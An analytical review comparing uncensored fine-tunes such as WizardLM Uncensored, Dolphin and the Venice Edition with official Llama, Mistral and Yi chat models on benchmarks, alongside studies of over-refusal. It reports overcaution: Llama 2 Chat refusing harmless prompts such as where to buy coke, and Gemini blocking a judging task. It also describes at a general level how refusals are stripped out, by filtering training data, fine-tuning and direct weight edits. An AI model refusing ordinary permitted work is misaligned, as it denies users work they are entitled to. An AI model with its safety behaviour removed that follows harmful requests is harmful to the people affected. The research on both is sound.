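| Test | Original 1.0 | Uncensored | Difference |
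|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 57.25 | 50.94 | −6.31 |
| HellaSwag | 80.88 | 76.64 | −4.24 |
| MMLU | 52.90 | 43.96 | −8.94 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.55 | 46.73 | −3.82 |
| Winogrande | 74.11 | 70.56 | −3.55 |
| GSM8K | 13.87 | 2.05 | −11.82 |
| Average of all six | 54.93 | 48.48 | −6.45 |

The uncensored model does worse on every test. Its MMLU score is lower by about 15 standard errors, which is too large a gap to come from chance in the choice of questions.

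The size of this gap is easy to miss because model pages carry averages from before and after the removal of DROP. An earlier post on Hugging Face gives the original's average as 49.09, including a DROP score of 14.07. Comparing that with the uncensored model's 48.48, which excludes DROP, makes the two look nearly equal. The page for Hartford's larger WizardLM-30B-Uncensored lists both averages, 52.32 with DROP and 56.46 without, although the other six scores are the same. *Remove DROP* (mrfakename, 2023) records that the tool that writes these results to model pages removed the test on 7 December 2023.

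The 11.82-point difference on GSM8K also needs caution, because it may partly reflect how the two models lay out their working. Xu and colleagues measured 37.15 on this test for their 13B model, nearly three times the leaderboard's 13.87. They used four worked examples instead of five, but that hardly seems enough to explain such a gap. The leaderboard cuts GSM8K answers off at a colon, which may account for some of it.

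Deleting refusals alone probably did not cause the large losses on the other five tests, because the two models seem to have had different training data to begin with.

### Which data did the original use?

According to the original release notes, reproduced in TheBloke's *WizardLM 13B 1.0*, the 7B model was trained on 70,000 instructions developed from Alpaca's, while the 13B model was trained on 250,000 developed from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. The 13B model also used a different prompt format, could handle multi-turn conversations, and had a batch size of 384 instead of 64. Hartford trained his 13B version on a filtered version of the 70,000-example file. If the release notes are right, he used less than a quarter as much data as the original, and it came from a different source.

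Xu and colleagues, however, report training their main 13B model on 70,000 examples, sampled at random from 250,000 that they had developed from Alpaca's instructions. This appears to be the same model, since its ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores match the leaderboard's exactly and its MMLU score is within 0.02 points. The two accounts of the training data can't both be right. If the paper is right, Hartford's data was much closer to the original's, and filtering becomes a more plausible reason for the loss.

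Xu and colleagues also tested how much such differences matter by training several versions of the 13B model, changing one thing about the data each time. The first three rows below give the effect of each change, and the last two give the differences between Hartford's models and the originals.

| Change | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 examples instead of 70,000 | +1.28 | +0.51 | +0.86 | +1.71 |
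| Starting from ShareGPT instead of Alpaca | +2.99 | +0.51 | −2.00 | +4.01 |
| Llama 2 Chat rewriting the instructions instead of ChatGPT | +0.09 | −1.76 | −1.83 | −1.79 |
| Wizard-Vicuna, uncensored instead of original | +4.27 | +2.77 | −0.96 | +2.07 |
| WizardLM 13B, uncensored instead of original | −6.31 | −4.24 | −8.94 | −3.82 |

The second row looks a lot like the fourth. Starting from ShareGPT raised ARC and TruthfulQA scores by a few points and lowered MMLU a little, much as Hartford's filtering seemed to do for Wizard-Vicuna. Xu and colleagues weren't trying to change how often the model refused, so an ordinary change of data can produce the kind of gains that someone might credit to removing refusals.

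WizardLM's losses are harder to explain. They average 5.8 points over these four tests, whereas the original's makers gained only 1.1 points by using more data and 1.4 by starting from ShareGPT. Together, these gains would cover less than half of the gap.

Filtering could be responsible for some of the rest. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on more complex instructions did better. The deleted examples were longer than average, so they may have included a disproportionate share of the complex ones. But the uncensored model averaged 54.6 on these tests, barely better than the 53.9 of a version of Alpaca that Xu and colleagues trained on simple instructions. Deleting a fifth of the examples seems unlikely to wipe out nearly all the benefit of the other four fifths.

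A problem in training is at least as plausible. In tests by Hugging Face, the 13B Llama base model scored 47.0 on MMLU with the letter-based method that the leaderboard later adopted. The original WizardLM scored about 6 points higher than the base model, and the uncensored version scored 3 points lower. Both versions of Wizard-Vicuna scored slightly higher than the base model. Hartford's 13B WizardLM therefore seems to have lost some of Llama's knowledge, and deleting refusals seems unlikely to cause that. The settings or the prompt format may have suited this model badly.

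### The smaller WizardLM

The 7B models should allow a cleaner comparison. According to the release notes, the original was trained on the same 70,000-example file that Hartford filtered, and his essay describes training a model of this size by the original procedure. Hugging Face lists his version's average on the six tests as 44.92. Judging the effect of removing refusals also requires the original 7B model's average on the same tests. The 13B original's score can't be used instead, because a larger model would probably score higher anyway.

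A comparison with the base model is a partial check. The uncensored 7B version scored 35.42 on MMLU, and the 7B Llama base model scored 35.1 in Hugging Face's tests. Training on the filtered data evidently did not seriously harm this model's knowledge, but added almost nothing to it. The 13B model's drop below its base is therefore not an inevitable result of using this dataset.

Single leaderboard entries can be misleading. A compressed copy of the same 7B model averages only 25.59 on Hugging Face, presumably because either the file or the evaluation was broken. Its scores are close to random guessing, with 25.37 on HellaSwag and 24.85 on MMLU (guessing gets about 25) and 49.57 on Winogrande (guessing gets 50). A later version of the leaderboard made such cases easier to spot by rescaling scores so that random guessing gets zero, as InfoQ (2024) describes.

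Yet the broken copy scored 50.86 on TruthfulQA, above the working model's 41.49. The leaderboard's TruthfulQA score is the share of probability a model assigns to the true options, so a model without the relevant knowledge can score quite well by spreading its probability evenly, while one that has learned popular misconceptions scores worse. The uncensored Wizard-Vicuna's gain of 2.07 points on this test is therefore weak evidence that it had more factual knowledge than the original.

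### Separating refusals from the rest of the data

If removing refusals gave models a large, general boost, both 13B pairs should have improved. The two pairs had opposite results, which suggests that any effect was smaller than the effects of other differences in data and training. The results don't rule out a small gain or loss in performance.

A better experiment would train three models from the same base with the same settings. The first would use all 70,000 examples, the second would use the data without its refusals, and the third would keep the refusals but lose the same number of other examples, matched for length and subject. If the second model beat the first but the third did not, removing the refusals would be the likely cause. If the second and third models scored the same, the amount of data would explain any difference from the first. Researchers would also need to check the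 deletions by hand, so that a polite request for a missing text didn't count as a refusal. They would need to train each model several times to see how much the scores vary by chance.

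## Llama 2 Chat and its uncensored counterparts

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as both a base model and an official chat model, Llama 2 Chat, and community developers soon trained uncensored assistants from the same base. This allows a more direct comparison than WizardLM does, because WizardLM's base model had no official assistant. On the leaderboard's tests of knowledge and reasoning, the uncensored versions have no consistent lead over Llama 2 Chat. But Llama 2 Chat refused many harmless requests, so users had a good reason to prefer an uncensored version even without a gain in knowledge or reasoning.

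### The 7B models

George Sung made the best-known uncensored version by fine-tuning the 7B base model on Hartford's filtered Wizard-Vicuna conversations. According to his Hugging Face page, one pass through the data took about 19 hours on a single GPU. The model became popular with people who run models at home. Its download page on Ollama, a program for running models locally, is titled *llama2-uncensored* and shows a count of 1.7 million, presumably downloads.

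| Test | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Sung's uncensored 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 53.16 | 53.58 | +0.42 |
| HellaSwag | 77.74 | 78.66 | +0.92 |
| MMLU | 47.22 | 44.49 | −2.73 |

Sung's scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, but the official ones come from three sources. The ARC score is for a copy of Llama 2 Chat on Hugging Face with 10% of its weights removed, so it is only an approximation. The HellaSwag score is from *TeaMs-RL* (2024), which also gives an ARC score of 53.07 for the intact model. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports the same ARC score for the base model, so *TeaMs-RL* may have confused the base and chat models, in which case its HellaSwag score is doubtful too. The MMLU score is from *When Benchmarks are Targets*.

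Sung's lead on ARC is five questions out of 1,172, too few to be meaningful. The official model's lead on MMLU is more substantial. Different test software could explain some of it, but probably not all. For the 7B base model, Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports an MMLU score of 45.3 and *When Benchmarks are Targets* reports 45.88, so the two set-ups agree to within a point. Meta's chat training seems to have raised the score slightly, while Sung's fine-tuning left it about the same or a little lower.

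Sung's model averages 43.39 on all seven tests. Without the faulty DROP test, the average would be 49.67.

### The 13B models

Hartford's WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b averages 55.14 on the six tests without DROP, according to its Hugging Face page. The page describes it as a retraining of the original WizardLM 13B, which averaged 54.93. The 0.2-point difference doesn't show that removing refusals helped, because Hartford also switched from Llama to Llama 2, whose 13B base scores about 8 points higher on MMLU. Comparing the model with Llama 2 Chat at least keeps the base the same.

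In *LAB*, Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024) compared the official 13B model with Labradorite, a model they had trained at IBM. They used the same numbers of worked examples as the leaderboard. The table lists their scores alongside Hartford's leaderboard scores.

| Assistant trained from Llama 2 13B | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 59.81 | 82.52 | 54.58 | 75.93 |
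| Hartford's uncensored WizardLM | 55.72 | 80.34 | 55.40 | 74.66 |
| WizardLM 1.2, by the original makers | 60.24 | 82.62 | 54.83 | 76.40 |
| Orca 2 | 59.73 | 79.86 | 60.37 | 78.22 |
| Labradorite | 61.69 | 83.15 | 58.89 | 79.56 |

The official model beats Hartford's on three of the four tests. Its lead of 4.1 points on ARC is about two standard errors. Hartford's model leads by 0.8 points on MMLU, but *When Benchmarks are Targets* measured the official model at 53.53 instead of 54.58, so the test set-up can change the score by more than Hartford's lead.

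The table omits GSM8K because the scores aren't comparable. Sudalairaj and colleagues measured 34.80 for Llama 2 Chat, while the leaderboard lists 13.27 for Hartford's model. Much of that gap may come from differences in how the models were tested, since the original WizardLM had a gap of about the same size between its makers' score and the leaderboard's.

Llama 2 Chat and WizardLM 1.2 score within half a point of each other on all four tests, even though different organisations trained them on different data. The base model scores close to both, with 59.4 on ARC, 82.1 on HellaSwag and 55.8 on MMLU in Wizwand's *General Language Understanding on Open LLM Leaderboard*. This fits the view of Zhou and colleagues that a model learns most of what it knows before anyone turns it into an assistant.

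Training data can still raise a model's scores, as the MMLU results of Orca 2 and Labradorite show, but neither gain came from removing refusals. IBM's researchers used another model to write Labradorite's training data, instructing it to produce only safe and respectful questions and to give the lowest mark to any answer with harmful content. Labradorite nevertheless beats Hartford's uncensored model on every test in the table. The screening evidently didn't stop the model from doing well, though screening out harmful content isn't the same as teaching refusals.

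### What differed besides the refusals

| | Llama 2 Chat | Sung's 7B | Hartford's 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Tens of thousands, written by people | Filtered Wizard-Vicuna conversations | Filtered WizardLM data |
| RLHF | Several rounds, using about a million human comparisons | None | None |
| Prompt format | Tags around the instruction, with room for standing instructions | Turns labelled as human and response | A sentence describing a helpful assistant, then turns labelled as user and assistant |

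Meta also used public instruction datasets, according to *llama2 7b chat*, a copy of its model description on Hugging Face. The biggest difference is probably the scale of Meta's human feedback, since no hobbyist could afford a million comparisons.

Sung also used a different training method, QLoRA, which leaves a compressed copy of the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This makes fine-tuning possible on one GPU, and may partly explain why his model scores so much like its base. A compressed copy of the base model, Hugging Face's *Llama-2-7B-GPTQ*, scored 52.05 on ARC, only 1.5 points below Sung's model.

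Prompt formats matter less here than they would in a real conversation, because the leaderboard tested every assistant without its chat template.

The uncensored models may also refuse some requests. Hartford warns on his model's page that no model built on Llama is truly uncensored, because Llama itself has "inherent ethical beliefs". He promises only that his will be more compliant than the original WizardLM.

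### Did Meta's training lower the scores?

*When Benchmarks are Targets* tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with the same software, which allows a cleaner estimate of the alignment tax. These are the MMLU scores with five worked examples:

| Size | Base model | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45.88 | 47.22 | +1.34 |
| 13B | 55.06 | 53.53 | −1.53 |
| 70B | 68.78 | 63.17 | −5.61 |

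The loss at 70B is large, and it's the best evidence here that official training makes models worse. But part of it may come from how the model chooses answer letters. The researchers also measured how much a model's success varies with the letter of the right answer. For the 70B model, this spread rose from 1.56 to 8.06 points after chat training, so the model had developed stronger preferences for some letters.

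ARC scoring used the full text of each answer rather than its letter. On ARC, the 70B chat model lost only 2.0 points, and the 13B chat model gained 0.6. Because ARC is a different test, these results don't prove that answer letters caused most of the MMLU loss, but they make a general loss of knowledge less likely.

Even a real loss would reflect all the training Meta did after the base model, not just the refusal training. Ollama also offers an uncensored 70B version, and testing it against Meta's 70B model would be more informative than the 7B comparison because Meta's model shows a loss at 70B that an uncensored model might have avoided.

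### Refusing harmless questions

Ollama's sample prompt for the uncensored model requests a recipe for "dangerously spicy mayo". The request is harmless, but a model that reacts to the word "dangerously" might refuse it.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 prompts of this kind, which are clearly safe but resemble unsafe ones. They cover ten types, with 25 prompts each, including figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Because a model that agreed to everything would score perfectly on these alone, *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly changing safe ones, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process (a running computer program).

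Two of the researchers read each reply and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Any direct attempt to answer a safe question counted as compliance, even if inaccurate. XSTest therefore measures over-refusal, not whether the model knows the answer.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, with Meta's original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
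| Llama 2 Chat 70B, without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software gives the model before the conversation starts. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 Chat fully refused 95 of the 250 safe prompts. When the researchers asked where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a "harmful and illegal request" and that it couldn't help them obtain drugs. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put violent words in a safe context, such as a video game, and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues think the model was too sensitive to particular words.

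The low refusal rate of Mistral's model is unimpressive because the model also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and still answered most of the safe ones. So, at least on this test, a model can be safe without refusing as often as Llama 2 Chat did.

Removing the system prompt reduced Llama 2 Chat's full refusals from 95 to 35. For requests for definitions, such as what LSD is, they fell from 10 out of 25 to one. The model's weights didn't change, so the model could presumably have explained what LSD is all along. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after criticism, including in an early version of the XSTest paper.

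A simple calculation shows how much this can matter to a user. Suppose that a model would answer a share $k$ of someone's questions correctly if it tried, but refuses a share $r$ of them regardless of difficulty. The share of questions that get a correct answer is then

$$(1-r)\,k$$

If an official model refuses 38% of questions and correctly answers 80% of the rest, the user gets correct answers to only 49.6% of all the questions. An uncensored model that never refuses will do better if it answers more than half of them correctly, so it can be more useful even if its answers are much less accurate.

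The 38% applies only to prompts like those in XSTest, which were written to cause mistakes. The calculation also treats a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal, which might be fair for trivia but not for a question about drug doses.

### What refusals cost in votes

Pasch analysed Chatbot Arena votes, which show how people react to refusals. He kept only comparisons with a single user prompt, so that no vote depended on a later attempt to get around a refusal. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on replies it hadn't seen. The categories separated refusals from disclaimers, in which the model raises a concern but still attempts the task.

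Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of all their comparisons, but only 4% of those in which the other model gave an ordinary answer. Disclaimers on ethical grounds won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Users seem willing to tolerate a warning if an answer follows.

Weak models might refuse more often and also lose for other reasons, so Pasch adjusted for which two models were competing, the length of their replies, and how closely the replies matched the prompt. Refusing on ethical grounds still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, so lower ability can't explain most of the penalty.

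Many of these refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to an ethical refusal. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. An unflagged prompt isn't necessarily harmless, but users judged refusals of these prompts more harshly. Those refusals won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for refusals of flagged prompts.

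A refusal makes the model much less likely to win a comparison, but most users of the site rarely saw one. Only 2.7% of the replies were ethical refusals. If a model wins 36% of the time when it answers normally and 8% when it refuses, refusing 2.7% of the time lowers its win rate by less than a point. If a user such as a crime novelist had 20% of their requests refused, the win rate for that user would fall to about 30%. This may be why some people found Llama 2 Chat unbearable and others hardly noticed a problem.

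Llama 2 Chat also refused often in real conversations. In the logs that Kireyev studied, the 13B version refused 68% of prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above a low risk threshold. Because the threshold was low, many of these prompts were probably acceptable. The model answered too few of them to allow a precise estimate of a refusal's negative effect.

Users may even prefer a false answer to none. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) and least satisfied with refusals. The model refused by saying it was unable to answer, not by raising a moral objection. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, when neither model knows the answer, an uncensored model that invents one could please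 users more than an official model that declines.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its replies, while the user's intent explained almost none. Developers of official chat models could therefore win back some users by refusing more tactfully or by answering part of the question.

They may not notice the problem if they rely on AI judges to rate their models. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than human users do, but found no such difference for refusals on technical grounds.

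### Over-refusal since 2023

The gap between official and uncensored models has probably narrowed since Llama 2 Chat, but it's hard to say by how much. GPT-4's XSTest results show that some official models were already much less prone to over-refusal in 2023. The studies from 2025 and 2026 don't repeat XSTest on the latest models, so they give no rate to compare with Llama 2 Chat's 38%.

Kireyev's results suggest that refusals by newer models may bother users less. A refusal from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced the share of users who sent another message by 17.4 percentage points. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimate was 0.2 points, with a range that included zero. These estimates measure how users respond to a refusal, not how often each model refuses. However, GPT-4o had one of the larger drops among ordinary users, and the people using each model may have differed.

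Over-refusal hasn't disappeared. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared how strictly chatbots moderate their answers on the web and through an API, the interface programmers use. According to Lantern, the researchers tried to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which replies were more heavily moderated, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the same task without refusing.

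The study also found that the web versions were consistently stricter. Tests of over-refusal that use an API may therefore underestimate how often ordinary users run into it.

A single test can also go out of date quickly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals by GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and could detect unannounced changes in company policy. Someone who gave up on an official model because of its refusals might find it more or less willing to answer a few months later.

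Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce over-refusal without removing refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model on harmless prompts both for being helpful and for not refusing. If methods like this work, uncensored models will need more knowledge to outperform official ones. In the earlier example, an official model that could answer 80% of the questions but refused 38% lost to any uncensored model that got more than half of them right. If the official model refused only 6.4%, as GPT-4 did on XSTest, the uncensored model would need to get about 75% right.

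## Dolphin and the official Llama and Mistral models

Hartford began the Dolphin family in 2023, and application developers now use it more than any other uncensored fine-tune. 10a Labs examined 1,643 GitHub applications that use an uncensored model and found Dolphin in 499 of them. It attributes this mainly to convenience, since one command installs Dolphin through Ollama. In the best-matched comparison with an official chat model, Dolphin does about as well on knowledge and reasoning but is worse at following instructions. The most recent Dolphins are harder to judge because they are built on models already trained as assistants instead of base models.

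### From Orca to Dolphin X1

The first Dolphin was a fine-tune of the 13B Llama. Hartford was imitating Orca, a Microsoft model trained on detailed explanations rather than bare answers, so he trained Dolphin on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He filtered refusals out of the data, as he did with WizardLM. In the notes to a later version, *dolphin 2.2 70b*, he thanks Microsoft for the Orca paper.

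| Release | What its makers started from |
|---|---|
| Dolphin (2023) | Llama 13B, a base model |
| Dolphin 2.9 (2024) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, base models |
| Dolphin 3.0 | Llama 3.1 8B, a base model |
| Venice Edition (July 2025) | Mistral Small 24B Instruct, an official assistant |
| Dolphin X1 8B (October 2025) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an official assistant |
| Dolphin X1 405B | Tulu 3, an assistant that the research institute AllenAI built on Llama 3.1 |
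| Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano | Trinity Nano, a small model from the company Arcee AI |

A further release, which Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describes, adapts the Venice Edition for role play and adventure games.

### What the makers promise

In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury object to how much control companies keep over models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company can change the model or its system prompt without warning, applies the same values to every application, and can see what customers ask. Dolphin's makers want to give that control to the "system owner".

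The owner is whoever runs the model, who may not be the person typing. One sample system prompt on the page sets Dolphin up as a programming assistant that should write only in Go, even if a user asks for Python. An owner could presumably also tell Dolphin to turn down certain requests, so owner control doesn't guarantee that the model will do whatever a user asks.

It is also not a claim that Dolphin is more capable than an official model. Dolphin's makers wrote only "TBD" under the heading for their own evaluations.

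OpenRouter's *Dolphin Llama 3 70B* (2024), a listing on a service that sells access to many models, credits Dolphin 2.9 with improvements in following instructions, conversation, coding and operating other software "when compared to the original". "The original" could mean the Llama 3 base model, which almost any assistant would improve on in these ways, or Meta's official assistant, which would make the claim much stronger. Some users who compared the 8B models found Meta's assistant better.

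### Ten sentences about apples

Llama 3 8B Instruct and the 8B version of Dolphin 2.9 share a base model. In *Why does this one perform substantially worse in some tests?*, the Hugging Face user QuamtumX asked each to write ten sentences ending with the word "apple". Dolphin managed one and Meta's model managed all ten, although at least three of Meta's are poor English, such as "The farmer's market was filled with baskets of sweet apple". The result is only suggestive, because QuamtumX posted one list from each model and a second attempt might have gone differently.

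QuamtumX asked what the point of removing censorship was if it crippled the model, which assumes that Dolphin is Meta's assistant with the refusals removed. One of the makers replied that they had trained Dolphin from the base model, and that the improvements QuamtumX was seeing came from Meta's instruct version. Another user said that Dolphin had also improved on the base model, but that Meta had better data. This user said Meta used 10 million high-quality examples and then ranked answers by human preference. Dolphin had therefore probably never learned to end a sentence with "apple" in the first place.

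*Llama 3 Base Is Unique* argues that all fine-tunes of the Llama 3 base model, not just Dolphin, have similar gaps, and blames community developers for concentrating on coding, maths and role play. When asked for the missing word in an innocent sentence, Dolphin replied that it could not provide the word "as I am an uncensored helper".

That reply is an over-refusal from a model whose makers had tried to remove refusals. It may have come from a known fault in the training data. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes warn in *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 70b* that a bug in one part of the dataset makes the model talk too much about its system message. They later retrained the 70B model without the problem datasets, according to Featherless AI's *dolphin 2.9.1 llama 3 70b* (2024). So some of the weaknesses users noticed in Dolphin 2.9 may have come from a correctable mistake rather than from anything inherent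 in an uncensored model.

### Dolphin and an official chat model on one leaderboard

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard allows a more systematic comparison using a different base model, Yi-1.5 34B. This model comes from the Chinese company 01.AI but has the same architecture as Llama. 01.AI released official chat versions, and Dolphin's makers fine-tuned a base version.

This leaderboard has harder tests than the first. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions that software can verify, such as including a keyword or writing a minimum number of words. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GPQA covers very hard science questions, MuSR has long puzzles such as murder mysteries, and MMLU-Pro is a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question. On the multiple-choice tests, Hugging Face rescales scores so that guessing earns zero:

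$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the model gets right and $c$ is the share it would get right by guessing. Dolphin answered 34.3% of the GPQA questions correctly. Each question has four options, so $c$ is 25% and Dolphin's score is 12.4.

| Version of Yi-1.5 34B | IFEval | BBH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that Dolphin started from | 31.2 | 43.4 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 41.2 |
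| Dolphin 2.9.3 | 36.4 | 43.4 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 40.3 |
| Official chat model, long-context version | 45.6 | 44.5 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 39.4 |
| Official chat model, standard version | 60.7 | 44.3 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 39.1 |

The Dolphin scores come from a table published by Hugging Face, and the others from a later copy of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The comparison omits the leaderboard's maths test and overall average because the scoring may have changed between the two copies.

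Dolphin scores close to both official models on the four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its largest deficit is on GPQA, where it trails the standard chat model by 2.9 points. Before rescaling, the gap is 2.2 percentage points, or 26 of 1,192 questions, which is only slightly more than one standard error. Dolphin leads both official models by about a point on MMLU-Pro, the only result here that supports the idea that uncensored models know more. But the base model scores higher still, so Dolphin's training may just have preserved slightly more of the base model's knowledge than 01.AI's did.

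The difference is in instruction following. Dolphin trails the official models by 9 and 24 points on IFEval, which tests the same kind of skill as the request for sentences ending in "apple". IFEval is also the only test in the table that uses generative scoring, so it is the only one where a refusal would directly lose marks, but over-refusal evidently didn't stop the official models from scoring higher.

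The 24-point gap may exaggerate Dolphin's weakness. Dolphin started from a long-context version of the base model, so the long-context chat model is probably the fairer comparison. Dolphin trails that model by 9 points on IFEval, less than the 15-point difference between the two official chat models. A developer's choices within one model family can evidently affect this score more than switching from an official assistant to an uncensored one.

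### Dolphin 3.0 and a misleading predecessor

Dolphin 3.0 scored 76.2 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. This was much higher than Dolphin 2.9.3, which scored 41.3 when built on Mistral 7B and 56.0 when built on the 12B Mistral Nemo. These models have different bases, so the new training data can't account for all of the improvement, but it probably helped.

Two Dolphins built on Llama 3.1 8B seem to offer a cleaner test of the new data:

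| Test | Dolphin 2.9.4 | Dolphin 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 27.6 | 76.2 |
| BBH | 9.0 | 27.6 |
| Hard maths problems | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| GPQA | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| MuSR | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.6 | 22.1 |
| Average | 7.0 | 25.0 |

The older 8B model's scores are suspiciously low, which casts doubt on the apparent finding that a change of instruction data more than tripled the average without adding refusals. The model got 12.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, when guessing would get about 10%. After rescaling, its score on that test was 2.6, while Dolphin 2.9.4 on a much smaller base model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, scored 12.3. A fault in the 8B model's files or its evaluation seems more likely than a real difference in knowledge, so the gap between this entry and Meta's official model probably doesn't show that uncensoring ruined Llama 3.1.

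Dolphin 3.0's average of 25.0 also can't show whether it beats Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without the official model's scores from the same leaderboard. Even with those scores, a clear win for either model could be due to its instruction data.

### How instruction data can help either side

To end a sentence with "apple", a model has to choose the earlier words so that "apple" can come last. Ordinary conversations rarely require this, but a very large dataset is more likely to include enough such requests. Ranking answers by quality also teaches the model that a fluent sentence ending in "tree" is worse than one that follows the instruction.

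Training on another model's answers doesn't teach that lesson unless someone checks them. If GPT-3.5 ended six of its ten sentences with the wrong word, all ten could go into the dataset as examples to imitate. More data of this kind could reinforce the mistake.

The mix of training data matters as well as the size. *dolphin_unc*, by pankaj9075rawat, reproduces the list of ten datasets used to train the 8B version of Dolphin 2.9. Two are for coding, one has 200,000 maths word problems, and others teach the model to use tools or follow system prompts. A model trained on this mix could well beat an official assistant at using tools and still be worse at rewriting a poem.

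Dolphin 3.0 used newer public datasets, including a million-example set from Microsoft and the collection AllenAI used for Tulu 3. Its makers also filtered the data with a reward model and expanded it with DeepSeek-V3, a strong model. These steps should remove some bad examples and add better ones.

Good training data can also put a community model ahead of an official one. Orca 2, from the series that inspired Dolphin, beat Llama 2 Chat on MMLU this way. If an early Dolphin had shown a similar lead, the detailed GPT-4 explanations in its training data would have been a more likely cause than the removal of refusals.

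### Starting from an official assistant

The writer who complained about Dolphin's missing skills admired Meta's 8B assistant, which could even reword poems to make them rhyme, but was exasperated that it refused to list swear words. The writer hoped someone would "liberate" the official model by removing its refusals but keeping its skills. Dolphin's makers later attempted roughly this.

OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) describes the Venice Edition as a fine-tune of Mistral's official 24B assistant. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned the fine-tune. The makers could rely on Mistral's training for conversation and instruction following, but they had to overcome the refusals the model had learned. 10a Labs reports that they used both fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights.

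According to OpenRouter's *new privacy focused provider drop venice* (2025), the resulting model refuses 2.2% of requests, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. 10a Labs attributes the 2.2% to Venice, so it is the seller's own figure. Claude clearly doesn't refuse 71% of everyday requests, so the prompts were presumably likely to provoke refusals.

Featherless AI's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025) reports that another developer counted 10 refusals in 100 prompts. If the true rate on those prompts were 2.2%, the chance of 10 or more refusals would be less than 1 in 10,000. The two tests must have used different prompts, defined a refusal differently, or run the model differently. A refusal rate is only meaningful for a particular set of prompts.

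The model's scores on ordinary tests are respectable. *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition W8A8* gives it 79.2% on MMLU and 92.2% on 500 questions from GSM8K. The same tester put another model through similar tests, a copy of Mistral's official assistant that someone else had modified to stop refusing. *Mistral Small 24B Instruct 2501 abliterated W8A8 better* reports these results:

| Test | Venice Edition | Other modified copy | Standard error of the difference |
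|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 questions | 92.2% | 89.8% | 1.8 points |
| MMLU, 15 questions per subject | 79.2% | 80.0% | 1.8 points |

Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The two ways of suppressing refusals seem to have left the same model with similar abilities, but both copies could have lost or gained the same amount compared with the official version. NVIDIA's *mistral small 24b instruct* lists 66.3% for the official model, but that score is for the harder MMLU-Pro, so it isn't comparable with the Venice Edition's score, which is 13 points higher.

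### Did Dolphin X1 keep its abilities?

The makers of Dolphin X1 8B set out to uncensor Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly "while also keeping the same abilities or improving on them". *Dolphin-X1-8B-GGUF*, by Iambackup, lists their results as 62.7% on MMLU, 60.8% on IFEval and a 95.96% pass rate on 4,500 commonly refused prompts, of which about 180 still failed. The makers list no scores for Meta's model, so these results can't show whether Dolphin kept or improved on its abilities.

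Dolphin 3.0 scored 76.2 on IFEval, 15 points higher than X1, even though Dolphin started from the base model and X1 started with Meta's instruction training. The makers don't explain how they calculated their score, and a difference in method may account for part of the gap. The uncensoring may also have damaged some of the instruction training X1 inherited.

The Dolphin blog provides direct evidence that this can happen. In a trial run with the 70B version of Tulu 3, Dolphin's makers produced one of their most uncensored models, but it scored about 20% lower than the original assistant on benchmarks they don't name. They concluded that the training needed more ordinary instruction data to narrow the gap, and added more when they trained the 405B version.

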